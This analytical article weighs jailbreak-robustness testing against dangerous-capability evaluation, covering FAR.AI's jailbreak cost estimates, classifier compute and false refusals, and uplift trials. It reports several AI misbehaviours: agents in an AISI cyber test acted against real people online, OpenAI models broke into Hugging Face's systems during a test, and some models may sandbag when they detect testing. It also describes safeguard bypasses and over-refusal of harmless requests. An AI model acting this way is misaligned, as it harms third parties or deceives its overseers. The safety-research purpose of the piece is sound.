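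Comparing counts understates the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many candidates. About 6% of the random candidates and 77% of the expert's were universal against Grok 4.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Both methods succeeded most often in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. This may be partly because some systems block biology requests before the model can answer. In the baseline test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's system blocked at least 97% of the plain biology requests but almost none in the other four domains, and Grok 4.5 also blocked far more in biology than elsewhere. But a system can resist attack without blocking most requests. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked no more than a fifth of the plain requests about chemistry, explosives,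 or radiological and nuclear threats, leaving the model itself to refuse the rest, and still had no universal jailbreaks in those domains.

Expert-guided testing found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology.

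### From zero successes to a minimum cost

An average cost cannot be calculated for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, since it would mean dividing by zero. But a long run of failures still limits how common universal jailbreaks can be. If each random candidate has an independent chance p of being universal, then

P(no successes in 1,000 trials) = (1 − p)^1,000

If each independent trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 trials falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Zero successes in 1,000 trials therefore puts the success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, because the limit for n trials is roughly 3/n. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have to test about 330 candidates on average, so the expected cost of a bypass is at least about 330 times the cost of testing one candidate.

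Timm and colleagues use a more elaborate version. They imagine an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests, drops the weak ones and runs up to 103 attempts on each of the rest to make sure it is reliable. The attacker stops at the first jailbreak that passes. The expected cost is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × (N / W) × R

N is the number of candidates. W is the sum of the candidates' estimated probabilities of passing both tests, so N / W is roughly how many candidates the attacker must try. R raises the cost if the successful candidates are near-copies, because the attacker then has fewer distinct ideas to find. With no successes, W approaches zero and the cost approaches infinity. The researchers therefore set W to about 3, as in the rule of three, and get a minimum cost of about $14,200.

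The formula also gives higher costs for the weaker models. A universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $24 by the simple average but $206 by the formula, because the attacker has to confirm that it works. The published gap of more than a hundredfold compares a simple average for Grok 4.5 with the formula's minimum for the two strongest models. If the formula is used for both, that minimum is about 70 to 140 times the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where it has any.

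Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200, but the formula estimates an average cost, so some attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of candidates were universal jailbreaks, someone who tried 100 would have about a 26% chance of finding one. Even at a rate just under 0.3%, a pool of 100 million candidates would contain almost 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The minimum also doesn't measure how strong a particular model is, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers give the same $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number mostly reflects how far they searched. A longer search with no successes would raise it even if the models stayed the same.

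### Mistakes by the automated grader

People could not read hundreds of thousands of answers, so FAR.AI had a small OpenAI model grade them. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, addressed the attacker's goal and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

To check the grader, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand, then reviewed every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

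False positives are unlikely to explain the results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even in chemistry, where the false-positive rate was highest at 7.6%, an ineffective candidate would almost never produce 54 false successes out of 72.

The missed successes matter more, because a jailbreak counts as universal only if its recorded success rate passes 75%. If a jailbreak works on 90% of goals and the grader misses 23.6% of those successes, the recorded rate is about 69%, which is too low to count. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. The grader can't have missed a third for every jailbreak, since the test did find universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. The red-teamers also deliberately chose a mixture of graded successes and failures for the two weaker models, so the miss rate in the full test may be different. Still,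 the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology deserves less confidence than their absence in cyber, where the grader missed 11% of successes.

Grader error is unlikely to explain the results for the two strongest models. The red-teamers read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They initially labelled five of the GPT-5.5 answers as successful jailbreaks but reversed all five labels on review, so these samples contained no successes that the grader could have missed.

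### Whether the answers would be any use

The grader checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. The people who checked the grader were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists. So some of the 385 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 could have produced confident-sounding instructions that do not work.

Researchers call the loss of accuracy under a jailbreak the jailbreak tax:

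tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak

If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured taxes of up to 91% and found that they were no lower for more capable models. If these results still held, counting successful jailbreaks would greatly exaggerate the danger.

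Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. One reason is that many jailbreaks disguise the request, and weaker models often fail to decipher it.

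The newer study also used better attacks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic attacks. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best result for each jailbreak. This is a fair model of a determined attacker, though someone who asked only once would probably lose more performance.

Timm and colleagues cite this study as showing that the tax disappears as models improve, which overstates its results. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals worked as an agent on a longer task, and the average loss was 40%. Serious misuse usually looks more like a long task than a multiple-choice exam. However, the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6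 Sol appeared to preserve its hacking ability.

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation for their conclusion, because it makes a bypass of their own company's safeguards look more serious. Their conclusion does not prove that the answers FAR.AI collected were accurate, which FAR.AI plans to test further in future versions.

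### A minimum standard and the attacks it leaves out

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. It requires models to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of a set of common jailbreaks reliably gets harmful help in the five domains. According to Timm and colleagues, developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several competitors already use, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activations. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet it.

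Failing the standard shows that a model falls to attacks its competitors can stop, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a model is well defended. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI explained that the standard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt, because they cost too much to run at this scale. These attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In a small test that Zhu and colleagues report, an automated adaptive attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's production classifiers, depending on the model.

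The $14,200 therefore doesn't apply to every way of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's experts, who had inside information, often needed only hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prices for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone without them would have to build or obtain similar ones, while an expert might need far fewer attempts. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would spend.

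The leaderboard's published results also stop at models from July. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates cannot be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because one successful attempt may fall far short of a universal jailbreak.

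### Why robustness tests need harmless requests

A model could meet the Minimal Standard by refusing every question about chemistry. FAR.AI reports no results for harmless requests, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether a safeguard blocks those too. This matters most for Fable 5, whose system blocked every plain harmful request in all five domains before the model could answer. FAR.AI tested it in July, a month before Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions, so some of Fable 5's robustness may have come from blocking ordinary users' harmless questions.

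Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show how badly a test without harmless requests can mislead. They sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes, first in plain text and then in a disguised form that attackers use. The table gives the share that each model refused:

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
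|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused 99% of disguised requests, whether or not they were harmful, so that figure measures how it reacts to the format and is little evidence that it recognises harm. Qwen's refusals of disguised requests still depended heavily on their content, but a test that used only harmful ones would rank Llama first. Refusing all disguised text might be a sensible policy, since few legitimate users send it, and the researchers take no position on that.

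The same problem affects rankings based on plain requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 leading models on biology prompts that described similar tasks at three levels of risk. Grok 4.20 best distinguished between the levels but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Half of the 18 models checked for partial compliance sometimes hedged on the riskiest prompts and then helped anyway, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

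Newer tests score models on both harmful and harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Some of the 144 are harmless questions about risky subjects, the kind a crude filter is most likely to block.

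SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how much two well-defended models can differ when they are scored on both hazardous and harmless prompts. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.7 answered at least 97% of the harmless prompts, while its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. These prompts are direct questions without jailbreaks, so the scores do not measure resistance to attack.

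Within a week, the share of harmless prompts that Opus 5.5 answered had risen to 56.7%, while its refusals of hazardous prompts barely changed. SecureBio attributes the changes in both models to system-level blocking. Developers can adjust that blocking at any time without releasing a new model, so a robustness score or the dollar cost of a bypass can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

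## The cost of filtering and the cost of dangerous-capability testing

A filter uses computing power on every request, and each false positive denies a user an answer. Dangerous-capability testing adds no cost per request, but the developer has to pay for it before release and again for later models. Anthropic has published fairly precise figures for the computing power its filters use and the requests they refuse. No comparable public total exists for capability testing, and staff costs for both are mostly unknown.

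### The computing bill

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers Anthropic described in 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. They based the estimate on a random sample of Claude.ai queries and assumed an efficient set-up.

The 2026 redesign brought the addition down to roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic. The same hypothetical company would pay about $1 million. Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems they built on the way there:

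| System | Computing, relative to the earlier design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (the earlier design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier (the production system) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the earlier design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The two sets of published figures are reasonably consistent, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

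The cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier, but some of that saving came from ordinary engineering, since a more efficient version of the large classifier would have cut the cost by two-thirds without any cascade. Other developers could probably make similar savings, although a probe needs access to the main model's internal activations. A company that rents someone else's model usually lacks that access and would have to pay for a separate classifier.

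### Harmless requests that users lose

The prototype that withstood Anthropic's private bounty refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Many of these refusals were unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues' improved system, trained to block the same range of weapons topics, refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the bounty, though participants had designed those attacks against the prototype.

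A narrower version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement, the increase was not statistically significant.

Anthropic describes the 2026 system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from 0.38%. The new architecture probably accounts for little of that drop. When Cunningham and colleagues retrained the earlier design and reset its thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the production system refused slightly more than the two systems before it, which used more compute. The 0.05% figure is the share of all requests that the system would have refused during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-positive rate could be lower.

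Claude Fable 5 has a much wider safety margin and blocked more benign requests. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) on launch day that the company knew it would block some of these requests at first. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on a user's first message.

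A rate per session cannot be compared directly with a rate per request. If a filter blocks 0.05% of requests at random, someone who makes 20 requests in a session has about a 1% chance of being blocked at least once, and it would take about 100 requests for that chance to reach 5%. So if Fable 5's true rate per session was close to 5%, its safeguards were blocking far more often than the system Anthropic had described in January.

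The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to the blocked request. Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, so someone asking about a lab result still gets an answer, possibly a good one. Research biologists lose more. Even after the August update, Anthropic said that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Nobody has published an estimate of what that lost work is worth. Anthropic defends its decision by saying that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for every user, not only biologists.

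### The people behind a filter

The computing figures do not include labour. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It has not said how many people that was. Rewriting the rules for the biology classifier, consulting experts and retraining took several more weeks. After the export-control dispute, Anthropic began setting up a team to watch for reported jailbreaks around the clock.

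Red-teamers are another expense. The private bounty paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about hours worked. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the red-teamers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The better-known figure of "more than 3,000 hours" is the low end of that interval. At the central estimate, the bounty paid about $20 an hour, which is cheap for skilled work because a bounty pays for results and most attempts fail. A company that hired the same people by the hour would probably pay several times as much.

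Testing also has to be repeated. Cunningham and colleagues had each of their four systems red-teamed separately, for a total of almost 1.7 million attempts. The results for the two-stage cascade depended on who tested it. No single jailbreak in the bounty programme got fully detailed answers to every question, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

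Testing the classifier alone isn't enough, because the software around it can also fail. During the private bounty, Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it.

### Question sets

The cheapest dangerous-capability tests use a fixed set of questions, for example on troubleshooting a failed experiment. A program puts the questions to the model and grades its answers. People only need to write the questions and provide a human score for comparison.

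No one has published a price for running the main biology test sets, but a general-purpose suite gives some idea of the scale. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), testing one commercial model on HELM, a collection of 42 kinds of task, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees in 2022. Researchers later found that they could use 100 times less computing, or even less, and still rank the models in nearly the same order.

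That saving is less useful for safety testing, where testers need to know whether one model has passed a particular threshold. A score of 40% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the model has passed a threshold of 36%. Testers would need about 2,300 questions to reduce the margin to two points.

Question sets also become less useful over time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi, a chief AI scientist at Cisco, says that when every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the test. Someone then has to pay experts to write a harder test.

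A low score on a good question set is fairly reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions can't give those answers to a user. A high score is less conclusive, because even if the model can explain how to fix an experiment, a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.

### Agent tasks and cyber ranges

In agent tests, the model is given tools and a goal and works on its own. In a capture-the-flag task, it has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack.

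UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, but an earlier AISI study estimated 14, so any conversion from steps to human hours is approximate.

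These runs are cheap. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) collects the prices that AISI has published since. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts would cost about $850. An early estimate of $12,500 per attempt for Mythos Preview was much too high because it priced every token as output, when most are input. AISI has not published the price of any run that finished the range. Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best Opus 4.6 run took around ten hours.

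Shorter tasks cost less. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running 78 such tasks five times each would cost about $3,900 per model.

Building the tests can cost far more than running them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber test, based on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about one such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000. A test with ten of them would cost up to $1 million before it was run on any model, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

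A cyber range also leaves out much of what stops real attacks. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside the network, faces no defenders, and incurs no penalty for setting off alarms. As long as the tester gave the model a fair chance, failing the range is therefore stronger evidence that a model is safe than finishing it is that a model is dangerous.

### How much to spend on one attempt

Giving the model a fair chance is the job of elicitation, and in agent tests much of it comes down to money. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token limit doubles:

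success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token limit)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a limit of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with a limit of 50 million. The second limit is 25 times the first, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the following 5.4 another 100 million.

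A low token limit can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit went up from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, so a fixed limit hides more of their ability with each generation.

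A larger budget does not always improve a model's performance. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget, perhaps because a model can run code to see if it works but cannot check medical advice in the same way. It is unclear whether dangerous biology tasks behave like the cyber tasks or the health questions.

The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the cyber study, suggests choosing the limit by looking at

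cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If 20 attempts at $10 each produce two successes, each success costs $100. The cost per success is high when the spending limit per attempt is very low, because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again when the limit is very high, because the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success between these extremes is roughly what a sensible attacker would spend.

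The same number is useful for judging danger. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that developers' safety reports usually give success rates with little or no information about cost. If a new model cuts the price of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000, more people can afford it, even if the success rate hasn't changed.

Repeating tests multiplies their cost. Hugging Face gives the example of a general agent leaderboard, where testing nine models once on nine sets of tasks cost about $40,000. Running every test eight times would have cost about $320,000. The results may also become outdated quickly, even for one model. Crosley notes that a newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same product name, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May, up from three in April.

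### Comparison with experts

A model's score of 60% means little unless we know how well people do on the same test. Measuring human performance is manageable for question sets. In one recent study, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

Long tasks are harder to compare because each human attempt can take a specialist a whole working day. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, collected 71 expert attempts at seven AI research tasks. Each attempt was limited to eight hours, for a total of up to 568 hours of expert time.

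Testers therefore have few human results for long tasks, where they need them most. In May 2026, UK AISI said that its estimates for long cyber tasks relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human attempts at those. A different group of experts might have been faster or slower. Testers can reuse a human baseline for later models, but only for the tasks those experts tried.

A model that outperforms experts may not enable a novice to perform like one. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that dangerous-capability tests should assess how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. To measure that directly, testers need to compare people who have access to the model with people who don't.

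### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, did longer tasks, usually one each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

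The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so human trials may not measure the worst case.

A larger trial in cybersecurity, which AISI commissioned from the American research institute RAND, had a much less dramatic result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, half of them with AI chatbots, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Most differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and that of technically skilled participants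 by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

RAND published those findings on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a second report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which made the first look outdated. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using models available in April. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total.

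The second test did not measure uplift in the same way, because it had no comparison group and the agent did nearly all the work. But once an agent can complete the whole task, the user's skill matters much less, and a developer can learn more from a $20 automated test than from a trial of 157 people. This works in cybersecurity because the entire attack happens on computers, but in biology someone has to do the laboratory work.

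### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of that kind. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

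From June to August 2025, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together model how a virus can be made from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though even this difference was not quite statistically significant. Participants with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

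Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made participants about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is consistent with anything from mild harm to a substantial benefit, but makes a very large benefit unlikely. The estimate is far below the fourfold improvement that Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in computer-based tasks. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

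The trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped, because so few people finished. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

8.57 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the completion rate without models, q is the rate with them, and 8.57 is the usual constant for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The researchers had expected 18.8% and 40.4%, which gives 72 per group, close to the number they recruited. With a true base rate of 6.6%, a model that doubled the odds of success would raise completion only to about 12.4%. Detecting that takes about 435 people per group, almost six times as many in total. The actual trial had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect.

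Nobody has published what the trial cost. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus, but Hong and colleagues do not give the amounts. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, wages would have been about $450,000, or more than $2.5 million for a trial with 435 people per group. Staff, laboratory space and materials would cost extra.

Even if run perfectly, the trial would have left important questions open, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The models also date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

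### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Active Site had the developers' classifiers disabled for the trial, so that nobody would mistake a blocked answer for one the model didn't know.

A simple formula shows how much refusals can hide. If a model refuses questions at random, then

measured score = true score × (1 − refusal rate)

If a model could answer 60% of the questions but refuses half of them at random, it scores 30%. Dividing by 0.5, the share of questions it attempted, recovers the true score. In practice, however, models refuse the most dangerous questions most often, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. Testing a version that does not refuse removes the need for this correction.

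When a study leaves safeguards on, a positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found large uplift with safeguards in place, and 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Without safeguards, the uplift would have been about the same or larger. RAND's first trial is harder to interpret because safeguards may have prevented some of the uplift. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Active Site's result is clearer because it switched off classifiers, but that does not remove a model's trained refusals. It also produces a score for a model that the public cannot use, as The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out about Fable 5.

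Testing an unprotected model carries risks. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to Crosley, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI found no resulting harm, but it paused its riskiest cyber tests and cut off the agents' internet access. In October, it said it was resuming most of its work. Less than two weeks before AISI's disclosure, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Capability testing therefore requires secure facilities, and testers lose time when one fails.

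Some models also recognise when they are being tested, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. Such a model could hold back in a test and perform better in real use, even with its refusals removed.

### Adding up the two bills

Public budgets provide the closest figure to a total cost for capability testing. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, compared with its current $15 million. The estimate includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, nearly twice the $13.7 million for running tests and following new developments. Computing is budgeted at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, and its totals cover much more than dangerous capabilities.

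Ben Cottier gives a lower figure in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI. He suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new models might cost millions of dollars a year.

The table lists the published figures side by side. For a capability test, a "good" result is one that suggests the model is not dangerous.

| | Published cost | Time | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open | When to repeat it |
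|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a filter | From 23.7% extra computing in 2025 to about 1% in 2026; staff costs unpublished | Continuous | Few users lose answers, and the filter stops attacks like those in its tests | Whether new attacks get through | Check after every retraining |
| Red-teaming a filter | $95,000 in payments for one bounty | About 1,700 to 4,700 hours per test | These testers found no universal jailbreak | Whether better testers would | After major changes to the filter or model |
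| Question sets | $85 to about $11,000 per model for one general suite | Unpublished; mostly automatic | The model lacks the knowledge | Little, if the questions are good and the model was trying | Every model; new questions when scores approach the maximum |
| Agent tasks | About $10 for a short task, $85 for a long range run | Around 10 hours for one long run | The model cannot finish the task within that budget | What it could do with more tokens or better tools | Every new version |
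| Expert comparison | No public total | 15 minutes to 8 hours per attempt | The model performs worse than specialists | Whether it could still help a novice | Reuse the human scores until the tasks change |
| Novice trials on computers | No public total | Two to five months | Novices gain little from these models | Newer models and more skilled users | After a large gain in capability |
| Laboratory trial | No public total | Eight weeks, about 22,600 hours | A very large gain is unlikely | Smaller gains and newer models | After a large gain in capability |

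### Is filtering the cheap option?

Filtering adds little to the computing cost of each request, but its total cost can exceed that of testing because the 1% applies to a bill that grows with the number of users. A company that spends $1 billion a year on answering requests would spend about $10 million on the filter, enough for more than 100,000 cyber-range runs at $85 each. For any large developer, automated capability tests cost less than filtering. Human trials might cost more, but their prices are not public.

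The 1% also covers only the filter, which offers little assurance until people have attacked it. Anthropic's three large tests took about 10,200 hours of red-teaming, using the central estimate for the private bounty. That is less than half the time participants spent in Active Site's laboratory, but the comparison understates the burden of testing filters, because red-teamers have scarcer skills than undergraduates and filters change more often than models. A developer that retrained its classifiers four times a year and repeated a 1,700-hour test each time would need 6,800 hours a year, or between three and four people working full time. Cheaper automated checks can cover small changes, but the two-stage cascade shows that these checks, and even a bounty, can miss weaknesses.

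Capability testing can save money on filtering if it shows that a model doesn't need a filter. Cheap tests were enough to show this when models failed them. The best models now outperform experts on question sets and complete simulated attacks, so only slow, expensive trials could show that their help makes little difference in practice. Active Site published its results six months after its trial ended, when the models its participants had used were no longer the best available. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model before release, instead of the weeks they used to get.

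## How capability tests and safeguards enter a release decision

A developer can defend releasing a model by arguing either that the model could not give anyone serious help with grave harm, or that it could, but its safeguards make that help too hard to get. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the first argument an "inability safety case" and the second a "control safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

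### The two arguments

The inability argument depends on capability tests in which testers elicit the model's best performance on the tasks relevant to a harm and find it too weak to help much. The result must also hold after release, when users may have better tools than the testers did, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what its model can do.

Developers use the safeguards argument when they instead find that the model could help attackers. They then have to show that attackers will not get this help, or will not get enough of it to cause grave harm.

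| | The model cannot give serious help | The safeguards make the help too hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Capability tests with safeguards off | Red-teaming with safeguards on, and a record of quick repairs |
| What defeats the argument | A test or trial that finds serious uplift | A bypass that attackers can afford, that leaves the model capable and that lasts long enough to use, or a route with no safeguards |
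| What leaves it unproven | Refusals during the test, or too small a budget for each attempt | Testers less skilled than the attackers, or a released version that differs from the tested one |

A single jailbreak does not always defeat the argument that a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's framework lists three claims that a developer might make about malicious users: that they cannot get the harmful help at all (robustness), that monitoring will stop them before they do too much damage, and that the people with access are trustworthy. A company whose model is jailbroken can still rely on monitoring if it catches malicious users in time.

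### Why robustness evidence becomes necessary

If a model lacks the ability to help someone cause grave harm, the robustness of its safeguards hardly matters for that kind of harm. A model that knows little virology will give poor advice about it even when jailbroken. OpenAI relied on this argument until the spring of 2025, when it wrote that its models' "own limitations" had so far made them safe to deploy even without safeguards, but that it expected this to change soon.

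Once tests find that a model can give attackers serious uplift, only the safeguards can stop them from getting it, so the developer needs to know how well those safeguards withstand circumvention. A high refusal rate on direct requests is poor evidence of this.

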